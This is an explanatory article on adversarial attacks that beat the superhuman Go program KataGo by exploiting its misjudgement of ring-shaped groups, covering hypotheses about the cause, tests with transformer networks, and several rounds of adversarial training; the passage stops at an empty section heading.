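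The adversary, by contrast, is a weak player against anyone but these programs. Wang, a novice, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The researchers also let the public play it on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ended up at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. In these games its search used KataGo's policy to predict people's moves, which put it at some disadvantage. The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have changed much, because its methods often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

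The adversary beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but beginners beat the adversary. Its wins over KataGo therefore don't come from being a stronger Go program overall.

### Are such programs still superhuman?

The LessWrong post argues in its title that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can beat the best ones. The post originally claimed in its title that Go had been "unsolved". The author changed the title after commenters objected that a game is solved when its result under perfect play is known, which was never true of Go.

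One commenter also called the original framing misleading because a computer had found the plan, with a substantial fraction as much computation as KataGo's training took, and people had only carried it out. If someone could query a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times and then use the results to beat him, it would be doubtful who had really won. Engadget's headline, *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, includes this reservation. The commenter had suspected that the weakness was peculiar to KataGo, but withdrew the suggestion after Wang described the results with other programs.

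The post's author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time and still get credit for their wins. Pelrine received no moves during the games, so he had to understand the idea and apply it to new positions. The author also doubted that Carlsen had any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit. Someone who found a pattern in his play would probably have to be a top grandmaster to use it.

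That last argument is hard to answer by pointing to the computer's help, because preparation might explain how a strong amateur beats a champion, but not how a program at beginner level wins more than nine games out of ten against one. In the Financial Times' *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI* (2023), Stuart Russell, another of the paper's authors, similarly warned against being too quick to call machines superhuman.

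The paper nevertheless uses the word "superhuman" in its title and throughout, and supports it with ratings. It puts Latest at about 4,500 Elo with 512 visits per move, against 3,845 for the top human at the time. The researchers estimated Latest's rating indirectly, without games against professionals. They started from ELF's 20 wins against four professionals, assumed that ELF would win at least 90% of its games against the best human, and added the rating differences between ELF and successive versions of KataGo.

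Such a chain of comparisons works only if a player who beats a stronger opponent also beats the weaker ones. This is close enough to true among people and programs that play ordinary Go, and on that basis KataGo is far ahead of any human. The ring attack is an exception, so the rating cannot predict KataGo's results against an opponent who knows the attack. "Superhuman" accurately describes KataGo's results in ordinary games, but it doesn't mean that no human can beat the program, since Pelrine won 14 games out of 15.

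The comparison with a human champion is also uneven because Pelrine could study his opponent before playing, while the program's network did not change between games. A professional who lost a large group this way would watch for it in the next game. KataGo could change only through further training, and Wu began adding ring positions to that training in December 2022.

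## Why ring-shaped groups are misjudged

KataGo's search fails on rings because the network rates a doomed ring as safe in nearly every position the search reaches. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu said he thinks this error arises because the network has learned a method of counting liberties that works for almost every group in normal play but overcounts when the stones form a large ring.

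### Counting by passing totals from stone to stone

A person counts a group's liberties by looking at the empty points around it and counting each one once. A convolutional network has to relay the information one point at a time, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. Each layer also has its own weights, so the network has to learn every step of the relay separately.

Wu thinks training would easily arrive at a method in which some channels carry liberty counts along the connected stones of a group, with a separate count for each direction. Suppose a stone has one liberty to its north and receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour, for liberties further east. The stone then sends a count of four to its western neighbour. If it receives a count of one from the west, it sends two to the east. Counts do not pass through enemy stones. After enough steps, each stone can add its own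 liberties to the totals arriving from all sides.

The method counts liberties correctly for a group that forms a line or branches like a tree, because only one route connects any two stones and each liberty reaches each stone once. In a ring, two routes connect any two stones, one in each direction, and a count can keep travelling round because the ring has no end stone. To avoid counting a liberty again, the network would have to track which stones a count already includes.

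A small example shows the effect. It is an illustration of the idea, not a measurement from KataGo. Take eight stones, numbered 1 to 8, and give stones 2 and 5 one liberty each, so that the correct total is 2. Write ℓ<sub>i</sub> for the number of liberties next to stone *i*. If counts advance by one stone per step, the total at stone *i* after *t* steps is

$$c_i(t) = \ell_i + \sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(\ell_{i-k} + \ell_{i+k}\right)$$

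In a line, the terms beyond the two ends are zero. In a ring, stone 8 is next to stone 1 and the numbering starts again. The table lists the totals at stones 1 to 8:

| Steps | Stones in a line | Stones in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 2 2 2 2 1 1 1 | 1 2 2 2 2 1 2 2 |
| 7 | 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 | 4 3 4 4 3 4 4 4 |
| 16 | 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 | 8 9 8 8 9 8 8 8 |

In the line, every stone's total settles at 2. In the ring, after seven steps, stone 1 has received each of the two liberties from both sides, so its total is 4. Stone 2 has received the liberty at stone 5 twice and adds its own once, so its total is 3. After sixteen steps, the counts have gone around the ring twice in each direction, and the totals are 8 or 9.

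The ring in the previous section's diagram has twenty stones and four liberties. After 19 steps, this rule gives a total of 7 or 8. The KataGo network that the adversary attacked has 40 residual blocks and therefore about 80 convolutions. That is enough for four laps, which would bring the total to 32 or 33. A real network is unlikely to follow the rule exactly, since some layers may stop adding. But even counting every liberty twice is a serious error, because a group with eight liberties wins many capturing races that a group with four loses.

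Wu also describes the error as a choice between two definitions of a group's liberty count. The correct one counts the distinct empty points next to the group. The other starts at one stone and adds its liberties to those of its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on without turning back, subtracting something when the same empty point touches several stones. The two agree if the second also keeps a list of the stones and points it has already visited. Programmers often leave out this list, and their code then works on trees but fails on loops. In a network, the list would take up capacity that the network could use for something else.

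### Too few rings to learn from

In Wu's account, networks do not misjudge small rings. Eight stones around a one-point eye are one of the most common shapes in Go, and a few layers are enough to recognise the whole shape at once. The table uses eight stones only to keep the arithmetic short.

Wu estimates that large rings not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In high-level professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years. A network that counts by passing totals along would therefore misjudge such rings in fewer than 0.1% of its training games, so training would do little to replace that method with a more complicated one.

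The 0.1% figure is an expert's impression, not a count. Wu found some support for it once a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games started from ring positions. The network's predictions for many rings changed dramatically within two months, which suggests such positions had been much rarer before.

Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the broad claim that convolutions and scarce data are the main reasons for the error, even if he was wrong about the details of the counting.

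### Breaking the ring without changing the fight

The LessWrong post expressed doubt that miscounting could fully explain the error, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on its inside. Wu replied that this supports his explanation. He argued that the ring must cause the failure, since KataGo handles inner liberties when there is no large ring on the board and fails consistently when there is one.

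He had also edited positions that KataGo misjudged. In many of them, breaking the ring removed the error, even when he kept the inner group surrounded and preserved the other features that matter for the fight. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside.

One way to make such an edit is with a crosscut, in which two stones of each colour meet diagonally so that neither pair connects. The diagram adds one to the trap from the previous section by changing a single stone, at D7, from black to white.

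```
    A B C D E F G H J K L M N
10  . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 9  . . . . O O O . . . . . .
 8  . . . O O . O O O O . . .
 7  . . O O X X X X X X O . .
 6  . O O X O O O O O X O O .
 5  . O . X O . O . O X . O .
 4  . O O X O O O O O X O O .
 3  . . O X X X X X X X O . .
 2  . . . O O O O . O O . . .
 1  . . . . . . O O O . . . .
```

The black stones at D6 and E7 now touch only diagonally, so the ring has become a chain of nineteen stones with two ends. The white stones at D7 and E6 don't connect either, so the inner group is still cut off from the outside. Black still has the same four liberties and is still dead. A person would see little difference, but under Wu's method the liberty count falls from 7 or more to the correct 4.

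Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons with three pairs of positions. They constructed the first pair by hand, took the second from one of Pelrine's games against KataGo, and slightly modified a position from one of the adversary's games for the third. The boards in each pair differ by the colour of one stone, the colours of two neighbouring stones, or the position of one stone. These differences don't affect the best next moves or any group's liberties or life-or-death status, and they change the score by at most one point. Yet in the first two pairs, many versions of KataGo's network evaluate the intact ring very differently from the broken one.

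These pairs are better evidence than the attack games, where many other things are also unusual. They show that the network reacts to the closed ring itself, but not that it counts too high, because any rule that fails on loops would produce the same difference.

### Two or three channels in layer 26

Wang and colleagues then looked for where in the network the activations for the two boards in each pair begin to differ. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly, and they were the same channels in all three pairs. The difference was fainter in the third pair, where the ring is alive either way. As a control, they changed a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

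They also ran the attacked network and a later version, which had trained on ring positions, on the same board. Training on rings had changed roughly the same channels of layer 26 that breaking a ring changes. Across the whole network, the two versions barely differed up to about layer 11, and the difference became pronounced only around layer 21.

The differences in layer 26 extend over the whole board, whereas a running count of liberties should differ mainly at the stones of the ring. The layer 26 channels therefore look more like a later stage, in which the network has already turned the count, or whatever else it computes, into an evaluation of the game. Wang and colleagues also say that the channels may not be the root cause.

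Like Du with ladders, Wang and colleagues compared activations without swapping them, so they have not shown that these channels cause the wrong evaluation. Copying layer 26's values from the board with the broken ring to the board with the intact one would test this directly.

In some games that the adversary lost, it had built a ring with one stone missing, and the researchers think the network probably still treats such a group as a ring. This does not fit the simplest version of Wu's method, in which counts pass only between touching stones and would stop at the gap. However, a strong player treats two groups as connected if the opponent cannot separate them, and a network that has learned to do the same might pass its counts across the gap.

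### Miscounts without a ring

Networks also misjudge liberties in large groups that aren't rings. Issue 877 on Leela Zero's GitHub page collects positions in which the program failed to recognize that a large group was in atari, or that a move would put it in atari. Wu takes this as a sign that such networks learn rules of thumb that almost always work instead of a general way of counting, and that some combinations of stones are too rare for training to correct the remaining mistakes.

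The adversary's first method mostly captured large groups that were not rings, and KataGo's losses to it support the same conclusion. From games at an even earlier stage, Wang and colleagues concluded that KataGo's early networks have considerable trouble judging liberties in various positions when they play without search.

Wu's method would count these groups correctly if they branch like trees, so it cannot explain every such error. Search largely stopped the early attack but not the ring attack. Plausibly, large groups are hard to count in general, and rings add a further error that is larger or lasts for more moves.

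### Why eyes may be a better place to look

When Wu tested networks on ring positions, they seemed to make the same mistake with eyes as with liberties. He expects the mistake with eyes to be easier to trace, so he advises researchers looking for the mechanism to start there.

Part of the reason is that a strong network probably doesn't count literal liberties. Go experts care about how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye, and the opponent can't safely fill the other without first connecting some stones. Capturing the group then takes three moves, so in a fight it counts as having three liberties. The number can also vary depending on which opposing group it is fighting. So a researcher looking for a channel that holds "the number of liberties" might find a much less tidy representation.

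Eyes are simpler than liberties because the count matters only up to two. Overcounting eyes also has a clearer effect. A group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, and practically every training game has examples of this. A group with many liberties but no eyes may still die if all the groups around it are alive, so it is hard to predict how a network will judge a ring that it miscounts as having thirty liberties.

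The same counting applies to eyes. If a chain of stones has one eye and nothing else, the network counts one eye at each stone, and the chain is dead. If the chain closes into a ring, information about that eye reaches a distant stone from both sides, so the network counts two eyes there, the number a group needs to live. The ring in the diagram has no complete eye, but Wu suspects that networks also pass along information about partial eyes, such as a point that might still become an eye, and these could add up around the ring.

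The timing of KataGo's mistakes fits KataGo wrongly treating the ring as having two eyes better than it fits a miscount of liberties. KataGo's input features correctly mark every group with exactly three, two or one liberties. If the network only miscounted liberties, its estimate should fall when the mark for three appears. But the estimate often collapses one move before the capture, when the ring has one or two liberties left. A group with two eyes can be safe with two liberties but can never be in atari, so only the mark for one liberty rules out two eyes. This evidence is only circumstantial, since search and other features also affect the estimate.

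Neither Wu nor Wang and colleagues have identified the circuit, the particular channels and weights that produce the error. Du, who had not studied the attack, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why it works. Du knew of a group in a research programme that had looked into a related problem about counting liberties and hadn't got very far.

### A Go program without convolutions

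The programs that have lost to the attack were developed separately, but they all use convolutional networks and AlphaZero-style self-play training, either of which could explain the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested whether convolutional networks were the cause by training a Go program with a different kind of network.

Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer, a design developed for recognising images. It takes the same inputs as the KataGo networks of the time, 22 board-sized grids and 19 further numbers, and keeps KataGo's output layers, but the part in between is new. The network adds a row and a column to make the board 20 by 20, then divides it into 100 patches of two by two points. It turns each patch into a list of numbers. As in Leela Chess Zero's network, attention can then carry information between any two patches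 in a single layer.

This removes the restriction behind Wu's argument, because information about liberties no longer has to reach a stone through its neighbours. In principle, the network could gather the liberties of all the stones in a group at once and count each liberty once, whether or not the group is a ring.

The researchers trained the program only on games against itself, with a method similar to KataGo's. Their strongest version has 16 layers and took 563 days of computation on one V100 graphics processor. It was slower to train than a convolutional program and weaker with the same amount of computation per move, so it needs a lot of search to play at a high level.

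With 32,768 visits per move, the program reaches an estimated 3,877 Elo, about the level of the strongest professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on FAR AI's website about the attack. The estimate comes from games against KataGo, but results against people support it. The program ranked among the top players on the KGS server, and with 65,536 visits per move it won two of three games against professionals. It beat Yilun Yang by 12 points, and lost one game to Ryan Li before winning another by 4.

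The transformer is also vulnerable to the ring attack. The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. That is close to its win rate against ELF OpenGo, and such a weak player would almost never win if the transformer judged rings correctly. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the transformer, and it then won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. They estimate that the transformer is as strong as top professionals at half that many visits.

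The traps against the transformer look slightly different from those against KataGo. The group inside the ring is usually small, and the board has little open space left. In one game, the adversary starts preparing the inner group on move 17, and the transformer completes the ring around it on move 248. The transformer captures the inner stones seven moves later, but the adversary plays back into the space and builds a new group there. The ring is lost from move 283 on, and the adversary captures it on move 335.

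Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits without a computer's help. He took care to give his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so the program could save its ring only by detecting the danger early. Its position was lost by move 208, and it resigned after move 244.

### How much the transformer rules out

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional architectures do not cause the weakness. More exactly, the experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without them, so the explanation can't depend on something that only a 3×3 convolution does. Distance is also an unlikely cause, because attention connects any two points in one layer and the transformer still misjudges rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

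But the experiment doesn't rule out Wu's method of counting, because a transformer could learn it too. To count a group's liberties, it first has to find out which stones belong to the group. Whether two black stones at opposite ends of the board connect depends on every stone between them, and an obvious way to find out is to follow the connections step by step. The twenty-stone ring in the earlier diagram passes through ten of the transformer's patches. If each layer passed a count from one patch to the next, the count would go all the way round in ten layers, and the transformer has sixteen. Nobody has shown that the transformer counts this way, but attention only makes a better method available and doesn't force the network to learn it.

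Before this experiment, Wu said in the LessWrong discussion that he had no idea whether a transformer would have less trouble with rings. He found it easier to see why a convolutional network would make this mistake, but thought other designs might make it too. The result weakens the part of his explanation about convolutions but doesn't affect the part about scarce data.

Tseng and colleagues also acknowledge that a much deeper transformer, or another architecture, might not have the weakness. They tested only one design, trained with less than 4% of the computation used for the attacked KataGo network. But KataGo has the weakness despite its much longer training, so the transformer's short training is not an obvious explanation for its errors.

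### Mixing convolutions with attention

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* makes a stronger case for attention. It introduces ResTNet, a network that alternates residual blocks with transformer blocks. The version for the full-sized board has seven residual blocks and three transformer blocks. The researchers compared it with a network of ten residual blocks, training both to imitate a million games between strong human players on the Tygem server.

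Mixing transformer and residual blocks made sense because pure transformers played badly in the paper's tests on 9-by-9 boards. Against a set of KataGo networks, a network of six transformer blocks won 40% of games, one of six residual blocks won 55%, and the best mixture won 61%. Networks apparently benefit from recognising local shapes before they combine information from across the board. Tseng and colleagues likewise found that their transformer was weaker than a convolutional network with the same computation.

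The researchers tested the networks on rings using 24 games that Wang and colleagues had published. They added an output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, with 1 for Black and −1 for White, and measured its mean squared error on the rings. They also had each network play the original adversary from positions with a ring already on the board, 30 times for each of the 24 games. The last row shows the ladder test described earlier.

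| Test | Ten residual blocks | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the ring's owner | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games in which the adversary's attack succeeded | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Ladders predicted correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The two networks trained on the same games, so the architecture evidently matters. The improvement on ladders suggests that attention helps with distant information in general, not only with rings.

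But the mixed network is still far from judging rings reliably. A network that answered 0 for every stone, meaning that either player was equally likely to own it, would have an error of 1, and one that was confidently wrong about every stone would have an error of 4. The mixed network's error of 1.07 is therefore no better than answering 0 every time, and the convolutional network's 2.58 is much worse. The researchers also didn't train an adversary against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had to build its rings from scratch, but 78% after the adversary had adapted. The mixed network's 24% could rise in the same way.

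### Self-play as the cause

With convolutions excluded, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining candidate. A program that only plays an opponent that matches its strength and judges positions the same way may have little reason to explore unusual strategies. It can then settle on a way of judging groups that works in self-play but fails badly on rings.

Wang and colleagues note that some idealised forms of self-play lead, in theory, to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The self-play that Go programs use has no such guarantee, and it can fail in games that resemble rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one rival and loses to another. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to beginners, which makes it a clear exception to an earlier argument by other researchers that this pattern matters less as players of a real game like Go become stronger.

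Self-play can also preserve an error when rings do occur. Suppose a ring appears in a self-play game and White could capture it. Both players use the same network, which rates the ring as safe. Black therefore doesn't defend the ring, but White doesn't attack it either, so it usually survives until the end of the game. The network then trains on a result that confirms its wrong judgement. An adversary breaks this pattern because it gains from attacking the ring.

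The transformer shared a second weakness with earlier, convolutional programs, which is slight evidence that training matters more than architecture. In the game it lost to Li, it misplayed the flying dagger, a very complicated opening pattern that had also troubled those programs. KataGo's developers had fixed this by adding positions from the pattern to its training, but the transformer's training did not include them.

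The weakness doesn't require self-play either. The ten-block convolutional network in the ResTNet study learned only from human games, and it also misjudged rings and lost most of its games from ring positions. That network is small and much weaker than KataGo, so some of its losses may have other causes. Still, a network without convolutions and a network without self-play both misjudge rings, and both were trained on games with very few large rings. If Wu's estimate also holds for games on Tygem, fewer than a thousand of the million human games had one.

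Scarce data explains why training doesn't correct the error, but not why the error makes rings look too safe. A network could just as well have learned to count a rare shape too low. Wu's method explains why the error goes in this direction, and the explanation also applies to networks without convolutions if they can learn the method too.

The two causes can also work together, as a commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued with a thought experiment. In it, a network's design keeps it from recognising rings in general. The network loses to rings in the top left corner, so further training makes it play cautiously there. The adversary then wins in the top right. Training makes the network cautious in the top right, but it loses its caution in the top left, and the cycle continues from corner to corner without end. If scarce data were the only problem, a network trained on enough rings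 would judge them correctly wherever they appeared.

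## Training KataGo against the attack

Neither of two attempts to train the weakness away fully succeeded. KataGo's developer added ring positions to the program's regular training, and Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which a copy of KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The resulting networks kept resisting the attacks they had trained on, so they avoided the endless cycle in the thought experiment about corners. But they lost to new adversaries, most of which again won by capturing rings.

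### Ring positions in KataGo's own training

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. He already used this method for other rare situations, and according to Tseng and colleagues, about 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from custom positions. As online players found other kinds of rings, he added those, and the share of games starting from ring positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

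Starting self-play games from positions with a cyclic group gives the network examples that its ordinary games lack. But neither side attacks a group that both rate as safe, so the method probably depends on some starting positions being close enough to the capture for the search to find it.

Wu saw the network's predictions for many rings change within two months, but the original adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps. By December 2023, the adversary no longer won any games against KataGo in the researchers' tests.

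The original adversary was a fixed opponent, but Wang and colleagues had already trained it further against KataGo's network from May 2023, after which it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues continued training it for several months against KataGo's latest networks, replacing the victim network as new ones came out, so they call it the continuous adversary. During training, they gradually raised the victim's search from 1 visit per move to 512.

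The continuous adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, 65% at 4,096 and 27% at 65,536. That network had received more than three times as much training on cyclic groups as the May network. The adversary's training, including all earlier stages, took 13% as much computation as KataGo's.

The original adversary builds many kinds of inner group, while the continuous adversary builds nearly the same one every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training taught it to defend against many versions of the attack, so the adversary had to specialise in one that still worked.

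### The gift attack

To encourage a different attack, the researchers started another adversary from an early stage of the original one's training, before it had begun to build rings. The new adversary found a different attack and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, with 6% as much computation as KataGo. The researchers estimate that the December 2023 network is already stronger than any human at 64 visits.

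The diagram shows the idea in a simplified position. X is Black, the adversary, and O is White, KataGo.

```
    A B C D E F
 7  . . . . . .
 6  O O O . . .
 5  X X O . . .
 4  . X O . . .
 3  X X O . . .
 2  X X O O . .
 1  . O . O . .
```

Black's seven stones have one eye, at A4, and need another. They can't make one at A1 while the white stone stands at B1. If Black plays A1, the group's only remaining liberty is A4, and White captures everything there. The group is dead, and White doesn't need to spend a move on it. KataGo's mistake is to play A1 itself:

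1. White plays A1. The stones at A1 and B1 now have one liberty, C1.
2. Black plays C1 and captures both stones.
3. White would like to play B1, which would capture the stone at C1. But the board would then look exactly as it did before step 1, and a rule called positional superko forbids a move that recreates an earlier position. White has to play somewhere else.
4. Black plays B1. The point A1 is now a second eye, and the group is alive.

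White has given Black two stones and brought a dead group back to life. The move at A1 would be pointless even without the superko rule, because taking back at B1 would only restore the original position. A person worried about this corner would connect at C1.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's website about the attack, follows one game in which this happens. KataGo's estimated chance of winning reaches 98% by move 24. From about move 117, the adversary plays stones that should eventually die inside KataGo's territory. KataGo first offers two stones on move 206, when losing them is still harmless, and repeats this several times in two parts of the board. On move 263 the adversary completes an eye at the top, so capturing two stones there would now save its group. KataGo offers them on move 344, and the adversary captures them on move 345 and secures its second eye on move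 347. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but on move 366 it makes the same mistake on the left side and loses the game.

The error does not involve rings, so the double counting that Wu described cannot explain it. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the points where superko forbids a move, but in the diagram B1 would get this mark only after Black has captured the two stones, which is too late. To avoid the mistake, the network would have to predict the mark, or the search would have to reach the position where it appears.

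More search does help against the gift attack, because the damage always follows within a few moves. An attacker using a ring can hide the capture from the search by delaying it, but the gift attack doesn't allow this. The adversary's win rate drops steeply once KataGo has more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo at 1 visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attacker has to keep the gift attractive compared with moves elsewhere, while keeping KataGo from searching that part of the board enough to see the reply. This becomes harder as KataGo searches more.

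The weakness does not seem to be a side effect of the training on rings. After the researchers reported it, Wu tested older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. Yet the gift adversary won no games against the KataGo network from June 2022, even when that network used only 4 visits. The adversary had probably learned to lead one particular network into these positions, and its methods did not work on others.

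### A bigger ring

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift adversary and the continuous adversary to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, now won none of 200. KataGo learned to resist the continuous adversary faster than it had learned to resist the original adversary.

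The researchers then trained a third adversary, this time against the May 2024 network. They started from the version that Wang and colleagues had trained against the May 2023 network and needed only 293 days of computation on one V100 graphics processor. The new adversary, which Tseng and colleagues call the big adversary, captures larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training to save computation.

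| KataGo network | Adversary | Adversary's computation, relative to KataGo's | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | original, trained further | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| December 2023 | continuous | 13% | 91% | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | big | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |

The computation percentages include everything the adversary inherited from earlier versions. Someone who already has the older adversary needs much less computation to attack the May 2024 network. The additional 293 days are about 0.7% of the computation used to train that network.

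At 65,536 visits, the big adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network, while the continuous adversary, which had trained against that network, won 27%. The continuous adversary's low win rate therefore partly reflects its own limits. The researchers guess that it had happened to find a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. A better adversary may exist, so these win rates are only lower bounds on KataGo's vulnerability.

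Pelrine studied both ring attacks and used them against the December 2023 network without a computer's help. The continuous adversary's method was harder to copy, and he failed more than 20 times against KataGo at 512 visits before he won. In the winning game, he set up a move that took a liberty from the ring and also threatened to cut off a large string of stones attached to it. KataGo gave up the string. It could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring. Tseng and colleagues think the ordinary-looking threat may have drawn the search away from the danger to the ring. The continuous adversary doesn't seem to use this trick, so it may be exploiting something subtler that Pelrine could not identify.

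The big adversary's method was much easier for Pelrine, who won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits, by aiming for a large ring and giving his surrounding groups many liberties. A year of training on ring positions had made the attack harder for an expert, but not impossible.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu mainly wants KataGo to play well in general, so he devotes only a small part of its training to cyclic groups. Tseng and colleagues tested what would happen if training prioritised defence. They used many more games containing the attack, and a new adversary in each round instead of hand-written positions.

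They began with the KataGo network from June 2022 that Wang and colleagues had attacked, and with the original adversary. Each round had two steps:

1. The victim trains on a mixture of games. It plays 18% of them against the latest adversary, whose weights stay fixed, and 82% against itself, so that it does not get worse at ordinary Go. Training stops when its win rate levels off.
2. The new victim's weights are now fixed, and the adversary trains against it, first at a few visits per move and then at more. Training stops when the adversary wins often enough or when the computation set aside for the round runs out.

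In the first step, each victim soon learned to beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Training all nine victims took 282 V100 GPU-days, about 1.3% of the compute used to train the starting network. Training the nine adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as the victims. In the fourth round, the victim learned its defence in 8 GPU-days, and the adversary took 1,195 to get around it.

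Few of the victims learned to win every game, even though their opponents played badly by any normal standard. With only 4 visits, the victims still lost often.

The nine adversaries described by Tseng and colleagues all captured rings of the victim's stones, but they set up the rings in different ways. The first made a small living group inside and got the victim to build a ring with an eye. The second made a very large inner group. The fourth, fifth and sixth claimed an area and let the victim invade it. The invading stones cut off a few of the adversary's stones and formed a ring around them. The seventh and eighth built inner groups with one or more kos, shapes in which the players can take turns capturing a single stone. The ninth settled on a small diamond-shaped group. A person who can defend against one of the nine can almost certainly defend against the rest.

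The ninth victim beat the first eight adversaries, but the ninth adversary, which trained against it, won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when the victim used 65,536. In training, this adversary had never faced a victim with more than 512 visits. Its training took 26% as much computation as the ninth victim's, counting the computation used to train the first eight adversaries as part of the victim's.

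The adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 had done much worse against the victims of their rounds, but the ninth adversary beats all of those victims, even at high visits. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on weak versions of the attack, so their poor results don't show that those victims were safer than the last one. The later victims therefore also trained against poor attackers, which may have taught them little.

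### Connecting the ring and losing it

The same training loop produced both the ninth adversary and its victim. An outside attacker would have only the finished network, so the researchers trained two more adversaries against the ninth victim without giving them access to the earlier ones.

One of them started from the same early version as the gift adversary. It leaves many of its own stones in atari, and the researchers named it the atari adversary for this habit. Its attack relies on a common shape called a bamboo joint:

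```
. . . . .
. X . X .
. X . X .
. . . . .
```

The two pairs of stones don't touch, but White cannot separate them. If White plays one of the two points between them, Black plays the other and connects. Strong players make this shape often and answer the cut almost automatically.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a long ring held together by several bamboo joints, then surrounds it and takes away its liberties. It then plays into one of the joints. KataGo connects, which leaves the whole ring in atari, and the adversary captures it on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many adversary stones in atari. The original adversary used a similar tactic before it learned the ring attack.

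| Adversary | Started from | Computation, relative to the victim's | Win rate against the ninth victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ninth | eighth adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| atari | early version of the original | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| stalling | original adversary | 9% | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 |

The other outside attacker, the stalling adversary, passes on its first few moves and then also attacks a ring. Passing so early would normally make little sense. When the adversary has Black, KataGo could win at once by also passing, but the researchers had switched on a setting that prevents this.

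The adversaries can win without searching more than their victim. They use 600 visits per move to its 512, but the atari adversary still wins 13% of games with no search, and the stalling adversary wins as often with 64 visits as with 600.

Some of these figures differ between versions of the paper. In the June 2024 preprint, Tseng and colleagues introduced the nine-round experiment with the atari adversary's result, an 81% win rate using 5% of the computation. The published paper keeps those numbers but first gives the ninth adversary's result, a 90% win rate using 26% of the computation. The 90% must refer to play at fewer than 4,096 visits, because the same adversary wins 59% at 4,096. For the attack on KataGo's own training, the introduction changed from a 91% win rate using 19% of the computation in the preprint to 92% using 8% in the published paper. The preprint covered only the December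 2023 network, so the new figures probably describe the big adversary's attack on the May 2024 network. The preprint also listed the gift adversary's win rate as both 75% and 91%, while the published paper gives only 91%.

### Why the defences did not cover new attacks

Each of the nine victims beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the one it had just trained against, likely in part because the researchers kept the games from every previous round in the training data. Forgetting, which drives the cycle in the thought experiment about corners, therefore does not explain the results.

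The victim networks struggled against versions of the attack they hadn't encountered. Tseng and colleagues give two diagnoses, the first of which is poor generalisation. After training on many kinds of rings, the networks still hadn't learned a rule that covers them all. A person can learn from one explanation that a ring can run out of liberties and that capturing the group inside will save it.

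The second diagnosis is that training had too little variety. Nine rounds produced only nine adversaries, each developed from the one before, and several were weak. The two outside adversaries had different starting points and soon found attacks that had not appeared in those rounds. After 500 days of computation, the atari adversary won more than 60% of games against the ninth victim at 256 visits. The original adversary had needed more computation to reach that level against the undefended KataGo.

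These diagnoses are closely related, because a network that generalised well would need only a few examples, and one that generalised badly could still become safe if its training covered nearly every version of the attack. The experiments do not show how much variety would be enough. The ninth adversary won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played. The same attack worked on both that network, which had learned from hand-made positions, and the ninth victim, which had learned from games against adversaries. The continuous adversary, which was trained against the December 2023 network, won only 5% of games against the ninth victim.

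The networks probably learned to recognise dangerous rings by their surroundings, such as the shape of the inner group, and kept their faulty way of counting liberties or eyes. That would explain why they resisted familiar rings but misjudged a ring with an unfamiliar centre. Nobody has examined the nine victims' internal activations to check this, and Tseng and colleagues did not test an input feature for rings comparable to the one Wu used for ladders.

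### What the defences achieved

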